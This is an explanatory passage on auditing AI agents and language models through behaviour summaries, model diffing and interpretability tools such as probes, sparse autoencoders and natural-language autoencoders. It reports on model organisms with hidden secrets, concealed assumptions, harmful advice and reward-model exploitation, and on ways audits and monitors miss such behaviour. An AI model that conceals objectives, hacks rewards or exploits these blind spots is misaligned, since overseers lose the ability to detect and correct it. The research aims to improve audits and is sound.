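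To rank the disagreements, the algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values between 0 and 1. An agent's value for a situation s is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and V(s) is the sum of both agents' values. If the leader ends up in situation s₁ and the other agent in s₂, the importance of the disagreement is |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|. Comparing the end points avoids wasting clips on trivial differences, such as when the agents overtake a car on different sides but end up in the same place.

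This formula works well when agents differ in skill but can fail when they differ in goals. Suppose one agent seeks the coin and the other seeks the end of the level. Each values its own end point at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. The two agents' values add up to 1.1 for each end point, so the importance is zero, even though an auditor would want to see this disagreement. An auditor looking for different goals could instead add up how much more each agent values its own end point than the other's, which gives 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

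Amitai and Amir tested their method on 74 people, who had to pick the better of two Frogger agents in three pairings. The agents' average scores were about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw the disagreements chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS videos. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect that the viewers got this impression from a single clip of the frog hopping between logs.

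In their other study, 45 people judged which of two driving agents had a given trait more strongly. People did significantly better with the disagreement clips for one pair of agents, but mostly because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent trained to keep its distance happened to show it in the bottom lane. The disagreement clips could also mislead, as when they made an agent rewarded for keeping clear of the car ahead look careless by showing it driving fast in an empty lane. When a summary has only five clips, coincidences like these can determine what a viewer concludes.

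### Showing the internal values directly

If the clips depend on Q-values, an auditor could look at the Q-values directly. Septon and colleagues tested this with agents whose networks produce a separate Q-value for each part of the reward, such as speeding up, changing lanes or staying in the right-hand lane. Some participants watched clips chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, while others saw still images of the same moments with a bar chart of the separate Q-values. All of them then had to work out the agent's priorities. After screening, 127 participants remained for the driving game and 159 for Pac-Man.

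The bar charts significantly improved people's answers in both games, while HIGHLIGHTS clips did better than random clips only in Pac-Man. One driving agent had a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, so its priorities were fairly close. For this agent, people were right 55 percent of the time with bar charts of HIGHLIGHTS moments, 44 percent with bar charts of random moments, 26 percent with HIGHLIGHTS clips, and 18 percent with random clips. In the driving game, the groups differed in accuracy but not in confidence.

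This is evidence that internal information can help, but the test suited the bar charts because its questions covered the parts of the reward that the bars displayed. The designers had chosen those parts in advance. For the CoinRun agent, such a chart could have a bar for the coin but none for the end of the level, since no part of the reward was for reaching it.

### Grouping trajectories by activations

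Clustering covers the whole collection of trajectories instead of a few moments. Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, tried it on Mountain Car, a simple control task. A car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, and unless it has enough energy it must first go up the left-hand hill to gain some. Each time step costs 1 point and reaching the top earns 100. The method works as follows:

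1. Run the trained policy from 100 starting states, spread evenly over the possible positions and speeds, until the car reaches the top.
2. At each time step, record the 64 activations in the second-to-last layer of the network. Each run becomes a path through a 64-dimensional space.
3. Compress the 64 dimensions to 13 with PaCMAP, an algorithm that tries to preserve both the local and the overall arrangement of the points. (Remman and Lekkas chose 13 because a simpler method needed that many dimensions to capture 99.9 percent of the variation.)
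4. Cut each path where its direction changes sharply, and group pieces that lie close together and point the same way, using an algorithm called TRACLUS. It labels pieces with too few neighbors as noise.
5. Put each noise piece into the cluster whose nearest pieces are closest to it on average, and repeat until the clusters stop changing.
6. Plot the clusters by the car's position and speed, and interpret them by hand.

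This gave 42 clusters. Without the compression step there were only 17, and some mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. Remman and Lekkas then looked at the region where the car has barely enough or not quite enough energy to drive straight up. In one cluster, the car accelerates right as part of a climb to the top, but one run that started there turned back to the left. In another cluster, the car switches its direction of acceleration. One run from there went straight up to the goal, while another went back up the left-hand hill first.

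They suspected that the policy chose poor actions in both places, and tested this by overriding them. In the run where the car turned back, they forced it to accelerate left for the first step, and the total reward rose from 17 to 22. In the run where the car switched direction but went straight up, they forced it to accelerate right for the first three steps, and the reward rose from 37 to 41. Each step subtracts 1 point, so the car arrived five steps sooner in the first run and four steps sooner in the second.

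The tests confirm that the policy chose badly from these two starting states. Remman and Lekkas also suggest that in the climbing cluster the agent infers it has enough energy to reach the top, but testing that would require changing the activations, not just the actions. They acknowledge that in such a simple task, someone who knew the physics could have found the mistakes by watching the agent.

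This method combines the two approaches to auditing. It describes behavior but groups runs by their activations, so it needs white-box access. Grouping this way could help when two runs look the same but the network processes them differently, though it could also separate runs over differences that never affect an action. An auditor could cluster the same runs again by position, speed and action, and examine where the two groupings disagree. The jump from 17 clusters to 42 is also a reason not to treat the number of clusters as the number of behaviors the agent has learned.

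### Written summaries of a policy

With clips and plots, people have to work out the pattern in an agent's behavior themselves. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, describe the pattern in writing. Their program uses fixed rules to turn each step of a run into a caption, for example that a locked door is ahead and the agent moves forward. It then gives the model the captions, with an explanation of the game and the agent's task, and asks for a short summary of the policy. For simple grid games, they used 50 episodes per agent. When the captions are too long for one prompt, the model summarizes them in parts and then summarizes the summaries.

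The model writes something different each time, so the program collects several candidates. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the work, used ten. The program converts each candidate into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors, and ranks the candidates by their distance from the average. It keeps the one in the middle of the ranking, because candidates close to the average tend to be general and distant ones tend to focus on particular details.

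To check the model's summaries, experts (graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning) watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. Recall is the share of the experts' points that also appear in the model's summary, and precision is the share of the model's points that the experts accept. Partial matches count as half. Across eight agents, average recall was 0.840 and average precision was 0.839. The experts' summaries varied a lot. For one agent, the model's recall was 0.500 against one expert's summary and 0.917 against another's. For one of the model's summaries, all the experts who assessed it rejected the statement that the agent often checks for walls around it.

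These scores measure how well two descriptions of ordinary behavior agree. If the model and the experts see only situations where two goals produce the same behavior, they may agree on the wrong goal. The prompt makes this more likely because it states the intended task. Given only the training levels of CoinRun, the model would very likely write that the agent seeks the coin. An auditor could leave the task out of the prompt and include levels where the coin has been moved.

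In a study with 192 people, 75.5 percent preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Participants also tried to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two for any of the three agents. Yet for one agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

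Some participants in this study liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the captions contain no record of the agent's reasons, so any such explanation is the language model's guess. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask for summaries that make testable predictions. For example, an auditor can use "the agent follows the right-hand wall" to predict what it will do at the next junction, but can predict very little from "the agent is aware of danger." *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, converting written explanations into transparent rules to evaluate them.

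### Comparing two language models by their outputs

For a language model, much of the trajectory is already text. The auditor may also have a second model to compare it with, such as the same model before further training. Describing how two models differ is called model diffing, and it can use either their outputs or their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two methods that use only outputs. They gave each pair of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. One method uses a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) at several stages:

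1. **Extract.** For each prompt, the language model reads both responses and lists the differences, stating which response has each property more strongly.
2. **Embed.** The program replaces the names "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder and converts each difference into a vector that represents its meaning. Without the names, "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up close together.
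3. **Cluster.** It compresses the vectors and groups the ones that lie close together.
4. **Summarize.** The language model turns each group into one testable hypothesis, such as that a model gives short answers.
5. **Assign.** The program restores the names and attributes the hypothesis to the model that accounts for most of the differences in the group. If neither model accounts for at least 65 percent, it discards the group.

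Kempf and colleagues then tested each hypothesis on 500 held-out prompts, which had played no part in producing it. A language model acting as judge saw both responses in random order, without being told which model the hypothesis favored. It chose the response that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. Let J be 1 if the judge picked the model named in the hypothesis, −1 if it picked the other one, and 0 if it picked neither. For a hypothesis h tested on n prompts,

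frequency: f(h) = (number of prompts with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy: acc(h) = (number of prompts with J = 1) / (number of prompts with J ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behavior comes up, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the right model when it does. Earlier work used a single score, which in this notation is f(h) · (2 · acc(h) − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10 percent of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt but is right only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

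#### A model trained to give harmful advice

One experiment compared a small Qwen model with a model organism, a version of the same model that had received extra training on risky financial advice and, as a result, gave harmful advice more widely. The table shows some of the hypotheses about the retrained model, with the single score calculated from the published accuracy and frequency.

| Hypothesis about the retrained model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Single score |
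|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Makes up facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% | 0.17 |
| Gives counterintuitive or harmful advice, often as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
| Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | SAE | 91.1% | 9.0% | 0.07 |

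The harmful-advice hypothesis is the most important finding, but it has the lowest single score in the table. An auditor who sorted by that score would read about short answers first. Its frequency of 3.4 percent is 17 of the 500 prompts, so its perfect accuracy is based on 17 judgments. By the same reasoning as for clean trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 16 percent. The frequency also depends on the prompts and would probably be higher on questions about money.

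Kempf and colleagues also had three language models rate how interesting each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. The plain statement about harmful advice averaged 2.67, while the odd one about connecting words averaged 4.33. So a person still has to read the hypotheses and decide which ones are serious.

#### The method with a sparse autoencoder

The other method uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, each ideally with a meaning people can name. A separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each prompt and response, and the SAE works on the reader's activations. The program finds the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets of responses, and a language model turns them into hypotheses. The method does not inspect the internals of the audited models, so an auditor needs only black-box access to both.

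Overall, the methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the SAE hypotheses tended to be about particular words or symbols. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the other method reported that the newer version used tables to organize information, while the SAE-based method reported that it used more pipe and hyphen characters, which the model uses to draw tables. Only the SAE-based method explicitly reported that the newer version used more mathematical notation.

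Only the language-model method detected that the retrained Qwen model gave much shorter answers, averaging 68.1 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 495.8 for the original model. One likely reason the SAE-based method missed this is that it records only whether a feature appears anywhere in a response, so a long response with many instances counts the same as a short one with a single instance.

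#### The assumption that neither method found

The hardest test was a small Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this. Both correctly reported that the model gave shorter answers and sometimes repeated itself or broke off, but these were side effects of the training.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The model did have the flaw, since it assumed the user was female when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. The researchers collected 200 responses to each of these prompts from both models. Fewer than 7 percent of the responses assumed a female user, and the models did not differ significantly. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

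The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two pieces of travel advice about modest clothing both contained the words "especially for women", but the judge labeled only one as assuming a female user. A better judge would not have solved the main problem, which was that the behavior hardly appeared in the responses. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals, or prompts written to elicit the assumption, could plausibly have revealed it.

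### What drops out of a summary

A selection of clips does not show how often things happen. Five ghost encounters from 50 games might be a sample of many or the only five that occurred, so an auditor should report the frequency of each kind of moment alongside the clips. Selection also leaves out everything the scoring formula ranks low, which for HIGHLIGHTS includes serious mistakes that the agent's value estimates do not reflect.

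Clustering tends to remove rare behavior. The method in the Mountain Car study labels pieces that resemble few others as noise, then merges them into ordinary clusters. These pieces may be the most valuable part of the data for someone looking for an unusual trigger, and worth reading separately. The 65 percent rule in the language-model method can miss changes that go in opposite directions. If retraining makes a model much harsher on some subjects and much gentler on others, the differences in harshness may split about evenly between the two models, in which case the program discards the group.

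Averaging hides how behavior varies with the situation. A model that gives harmful advice on 3.4 percent of all prompts might do so on most questions about one subject and never on any other. An average over thousands of transcripts can also hide a single incriminating one. Written summaries can have a similar effect. An event that occurs in one episode out of 50 can be lost in any round of summarizing, or when a middling candidate summary is chosen over one that mentions it.

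An auditor can estimate how much a summary misses by reading a random sample of the trajectories it left out. If a sample of 300 contains no new kind of behavior, then by the 3/n rule such behavior probably makes up less than about 1 percent of the omitted trajectories.

### Testing a summary on held-out behavior

An auditor can test whether a summary is accurate by using it to predict runs that played no part in writing it:

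1. Set aside some situations before making the summary, and add others that differ from them in ways that matter, such as levels with moved coins.
2. Rewrite each claim as a prediction that could turn out false.
3. Give the summary to a person or language model who has not seen the agent, and ask for a prediction in each situation.
4. Run the agent and count how many predictions were right, separately for familiar and unfamiliar situations.
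5. Compare the result with predictions made without the summary.

The last step matters because the agent's behavior is easy to predict in many situations. Someone who knew only that the CoinRun agent plays platform games well would correctly predict that it jumps over gaps, so the summary is useful only to the extent that it improves on such guesses.

Testing many hypotheses at once also produces false successes. Suppose an auditor checks 40 hypotheses about two identical models, and the judge gives a verdict on all 500 prompts for each one. Each hypothesis has about a 1.4 percent chance of reaching 55 percent accuracy by luck. If the hypotheses are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 44 percent. The auditor should set a stricter threshold or test the hypotheses that pass on another batch of prompts.

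A direct count is better than a judge's opinion where one is possible. Kempf and colleagues searched the Gemini responses for table formatting and found that it rose from 0.7 percent of responses in the older version to 13.9 percent in the newer one. The judge's frequency for the corresponding hypothesis was 11.4 percent, which roughly agrees with the count. Implicit assumptions and bad advice have no simple marker to search for, so an auditor should read a sample of the judge's decisions about them.

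Held-out prompts can expose false claims in a summary but are much worse at revealing omissions. The 500 held-out prompts for the Gemma model came from the same collection as the first 1,000, so they were just as unlikely to reveal the model's assumption about the user. The hypotheses about short and repetitive answers passed the test, with accuracies of 97.3 and 94.1 percent, but no hypothesis mentioned the flaw the researchers were looking for.

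## Reading an agent's activations

The small Gemma model in the last example assumed that its users were women, but its ordinary answers hardly showed this. Internal inspection is meant for such cases, because a network may represent something that seldom or never appears in its output. But activations are only numbers, so an auditor has to establish what a pattern in them means and that the agent's behavior depends on it.

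### The steps of an inspection

1. **Choose inputs.** Pairs that differ in one respect work best, such as the same CoinRun level with the coin in two places.
2. **Choose where to read.** A network computes in layers, each working on the output of the one before. A language model also has a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. In a model with 60 layers, a transcript of 10,000 tokens produces 600,000 such lists, so the auditor has to pick a few.
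3. **Read** the activations with one of the tools described below.
4. **Form a hypothesis** that predicts something about behavior, such as "the agent turns left because it represents a wall on the right."
5. **Intervene.** Change the activations and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. Make a change of the same size in a random direction for comparison.
6. **Check** the hypothesis on new situations without any intervention.

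Many published readings stop at step 4.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. The auditor runs the agent on many inputs, records the activations h each time, and labels each recording according to whether the property holds. A linear probe then estimates the probability of the property as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The list of weights w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

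Suppose a layer of the CoinRun agent had only two activations, and a probe for "the coin is in view" had learned w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. With the coin in view, the activations are (1, 0.5). The score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a probability of 0.73. With the coin out of view, the activations are (0, 1) and the score is −1.5, which gives a probability of 0.18, so the probe distinguishes the two situations.

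But suppose the next layer determines whether the agent jumps by adding the first activation to twice the second. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2 with the coin in view and 0 + 2 = 2 without it, so the agent acts the same either way. The coin's presence can be decoded from these activations even though it doesn't affect the decision to jump.

### Testing whether the agent uses the information

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, to see how its behavior changes. In the example, the auditor can add w to the activations of the run without a coin, which changes them from (0, 1) to (2, 0) and raises the probe's probability from 0.18 to 0.97. This rise is not evidence, because adding w always raises the score by w · w, here 5, whatever the rest of the network does. The evidence has to come from behavior, and steering leaves the next layer's sum at 2. If that layer had used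 only the first activation, its input would have risen from 0 to 2, and the agent might have jumped.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. The auditor runs the agent with the coin and without it, then repeats the second run with the activations of one layer replaced by those from the first. If the agent now acts as it did with the coin, something in that layer carries the difference. Auditors can express the effect as a fraction:

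effect = (patched − original)/(donor − original)

If the agent jumps with probability 0.1 in the original run, 0.9 in the donor run and 0.7 after patching, the effect is 0.6/0.8, or 75 percent.

Patching inserts activations that the network really produced, whereas a large steering vector may push it into a state that never occurs naturally, where odd behavior reveals little. But a patch transfers everything the layer held at that point, so it is better for locating the relevant information than for identifying it. With either method, an intervention may fail because the network doesn't use the information or because it holds a second copy elsewhere. Some readable features are also more effective for steering than others. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether steering with it will change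 behavior.

### Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

A probe can only find a property that the auditor has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. In a common version, it computes a long list of feature values f from the activations h, and then rebuilds the activations from the features:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with only a few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the activations, and an auditor can use it to steer the agent. To name a feature, a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate it most and looks for what they have in common.

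The logit lens is simpler still and needs no training. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final layer's activations by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to an earlier layer's activations. The output is a list of tokens with probabilities, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped computing at that layer.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, tested the logit lens and an SAE on models with a known secret. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, each to give hints about one secret word without ever naming it. The word appears nowhere in that copy's training conversations or prompt. For the logit lens, they averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response and dropped any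 token the model had written. For the SAE, they took the features with the highest average activity. They counted a method as successful on a model if it found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Access | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | Black-box | 0% |
| Elaborate prompts written by another model | Black-box | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer with a phrase such as "My secret word is", after three turns of play | Black-box | 70% |
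| Having another model guess from the hints | Black-box | 95% |
| Logit lens, best guess / five best | White-box | 35% / 75% |
| SAE, best guess / five best | White-box | 35% / 55% |

The most successful method did not look inside the models. Cywiński and colleagues give it little weight because these models give hints about the secret, and a model hiding an objective would not. That is reasonable, but the white-box results also overstate how well those tools would work in a real audit. The researchers chose layer 32 because they had seen it often reveal the word, whereas an auditor who doesn't know the secret would have to guess the layer. The logit lens also suits a secret that is a single token, and an objective is more than one token.

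The lens can work poorly at early layers, where the activations may not be in a form that the final matrix can decode. A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, replaces that matrix with one estimated from derivatives, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) group similar activations, estimate a separate matrix for each group, and give little weight to groups that produce poor readings. They report that this version more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

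### Descriptions in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It receives an activation and a question such as "What language is this text in?" and writes an answer. Its training needs examples with known answers. In one common dataset, a conversation begins with an instruction, such as constructing a paradox involving quantum mechanics. Researchers take activations from later in the conversation and pair them with questions that the instruction answers.

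Oracles are convenient, but the question can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10 percent. When asked about a model's response to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave a made-up rationale about memorable brand names.

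The same researchers, at Anthropic, introduced the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which works without questions or known answers. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h, inserted into a fixed prompt where the vector for a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

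FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 percent of what one would get by always guessing the mean.

If training starts from plain copies, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 write short descriptions of what a language model might be attending to at a given point in a text. They trained the verbalizer to turn the matching activations into these descriptions and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that helped the reconstructor rebuild the activations, while the reconstructor learned to use that text. This raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

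This training doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. They also tried five tasks in which they knew what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training, though on one task only from 83 to 86 percent.

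To test causal influence, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The model tended to end the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed rabbit to mouse, habit to house and carrots to cheese throughout the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", but it produced the intended kind of ending only about half the time, and some lines were garbled.

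Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the vector might just have promoted that word. A second test avoided this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the result, it gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. This is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used. But the behavior was fragile, and it did not appear when the researchers ran the same prompt through Anthropic's public service.

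### What inspection added in three game-playing agents

Agents in small games are easier to examine thoroughly, and in three cases researchers have compared an agent's internals with its behavior.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a CoinRun agent. Its behavior showed that it finished levels and sometimes died, but not which objects on the screen it had reacted to. The researchers used attribution to estimate how much each activation in a hidden layer raised or lowered the output of the value function, the agent's estimate of future reward. In its simplest form, attribution multiplies each activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation. They also compressed the layer's channels into a few groups and found that these groups responded to recognizable objects in the game. A viewer could then see, frame by frame, which objects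 made the agent expect success or failure.

They then edited the network so that it no longer detected certain hazards, and the agent failed at those hazards more often, which shows that it had been using the detectors. The method worked best on agents trained on a wide variety of levels. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), a study of an agent that plays Minecraft, cites this work in warning that techniques developed for image classifiers often fail on agents trained by reinforcement learning.

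Attribution to the value function is also of limited use in an audit, because the critic and the actor can learn different goals, as they did in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent. An auditor who wants to predict actions should also trace attribution to the actor's output.

Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained in mazes with cheese near the top-right corner in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. This behavior suggested a mixture of goals but didn't show how the network represented them. The researchers found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the cheese's position. When they edited these activations to mark a different square, they could partly redirect the agent to it.

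The network stored copies of the cheese's position in multiple channels, so editing one channel left the other copies in place and had only a partial effect. An auditor who edited a single channel and saw little change might have wrongly concluded that the agent ignored the cheese.

The most complete of the three studies, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), concerns planning in an agent that plays Sokoban without a built-in model of the game. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's network has three layers and goes through three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier researchers had noticed that such agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first. Planning could explain this behavior,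 but so could elaborate rules of thumb.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would have to specify, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes to predict these values on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. A probe for one square read only the 32 activations at the matching position in the network, so it had 160 weights and little capacity to compute the answer itself. As a check, they trained other probes directly on the picture of the board, and these did far worse. Adding the neighboring squares' activations to the original probes' input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores information about a square at that square's own position.

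Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of the routes the agent is going to take. The maps usually connected boxes to targets, though often with a flaw such as a missing arrow. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the maps matched its later moves more closely. Some maps seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once, and some replaced an obvious route that didn't work with a longer one. The evidence that the agent searches this way comes from examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the maps exist.

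To find out whether the agent acts on these maps, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In 200 levels the two routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. For comparison, they repeated everything with random vectors of similar size.

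| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors diverted the agent surprisingly often, in about 30 percent of the levels. The rate varied widely across the five sets the researchers tried, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points. Someone who ran no control, or only one, could badly misjudge how specific the effect was. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, at 80.6 percent compared with 4.1 percent for random vectors.

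The researchers also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from standing still only when the probes could decode its plans well. The agent's behavior had shown that extra time helps it. By inspecting its activations, the researchers learned what it does with that time and could change a plan before the agent carried it out. But they knew the game well enough to guess what a plan would contain, and the network's layout matched the board square by square, two advantages that an auditor of a language-model agent usually lacks.

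### How readings go wrong

A probe learns whatever separates its labeled examples. If an auditor trains a probe for "the coin is ahead" on ordinary CoinRun levels, the probe may instead detect "the end wall is ahead", and it would still pass every test on ordinary levels. As with behavior, the auditor can check for this by testing on levels where the coin has been moved.

Feature names carry a similar risk, because they come from the inputs on which a feature is most active. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Someone who had seen only the cat pictures that activated it most would have named it "cat" and misread its response to cars in street scenes. An SAE can also lack a feature for what the auditor is looking for, so the absence of a "deception" feature is poor evidence that a model is honest.

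NLAs have the opposite problem of including things that are not there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA explanations against the texts the model had read and found a substantial rate of false statements, which did not fall as training went on. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements about a text's theme are more often true than names or quotations, and statements that recur over several neighboring tokens are more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true statement from an explanation also tends to hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true.

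All of these checks compare statements about the input with the input itself. This method can't verify a statement about what the model was considering. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might infer a plausible thought that the activation does not contain.

An explanation may also omit the most important fact. Sood's 2026 reply, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, tested two publicly released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Each model answered survey questions twice, once plainly and once with added pressure, such as a sentence stating that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted the model as swayed if its answer moved to the suggested option, then used a simple classifier to try to predict from the words of the NLA's explanation whether the model had been swayed. The scores below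 run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

| Pressure | From the model's answer alone | From the NLA's text | From a linear probe on the same activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person states a preference | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.683 |
| Most people chose this option | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.859 |

The classifier could recover the model's answer almost perfectly from the text, with scores of at least 0.98, and usually the direction of the pressure as well. But on whether the pressure had changed the answer, the text was no more useful than the answer by itself. The information was available, since a probe found it in the same activations. (As Sood points out, the probe had been trained for exactly this question, so the comparison doesn't make probes the better monitor in general.)

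Sood suspects that the training objective caused the failures in the table. Adding a true sentence about whether the model had been swayed improved the reconstruction no more than adding a false one, so training didn't reward the verbalizer for including the true one. But that test used a different set of questions, on which the NLA's text did predict swaying fairly well, with scores from 0.829 to 0.920, so it doesn't fully explain the failures. Both NLAs were also small, and larger ones may do better.

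In another test, Sood planted an unusual word in the explanation of every swayed run and in none of the others, then asked a language model to pick the swayed run from each pair. This judge was right 43 percent of the time for the Qwen model and 70.5 percent for the Gemma model. So when a language model reads such explanations in bulk and finds nothing, they may still contain the evidence.

What an NLA finds also depends on which layer it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model organism that had learned to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. An NLA reading a layer just before the middle of the network produced explanations that mentioned these flaws as such. One reading a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits the model had acquired but not the reason behind them, so an auditor with only the later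 layer would have missed the cause. The rhyme experiment had the same difficulty. Completely replacing the activations with the edited version had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers could use the layer in which earlier work had located the plan.

The results also depend on which tokens are examined. In one safety test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but explanations from 50 random tokens of each response revealed this less often than reading the response itself. Even explanations from tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

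Different tools fail on different kinds of information, which is a reason to use more than one. Linear probes and SAEs may miss information that the network does not store as a direction. NLAs might read such information, but they could miss anything that a model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger that it cannot describe but other methods can detect. They use NLAs to suggest explanations, then test these by other means.

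### What interpretability teams favor now

Two of the best-known teams have given up complete reverse engineering as their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a turn toward solving particular safety problems directly and measuring progress by results. Similarly, Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that Anthropic's team has shifted its focus over the past year to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. This includes tracing the causes of unwanted behavior and white-box monitoring, which means checking a model's activations for signs of trouble during training or use.

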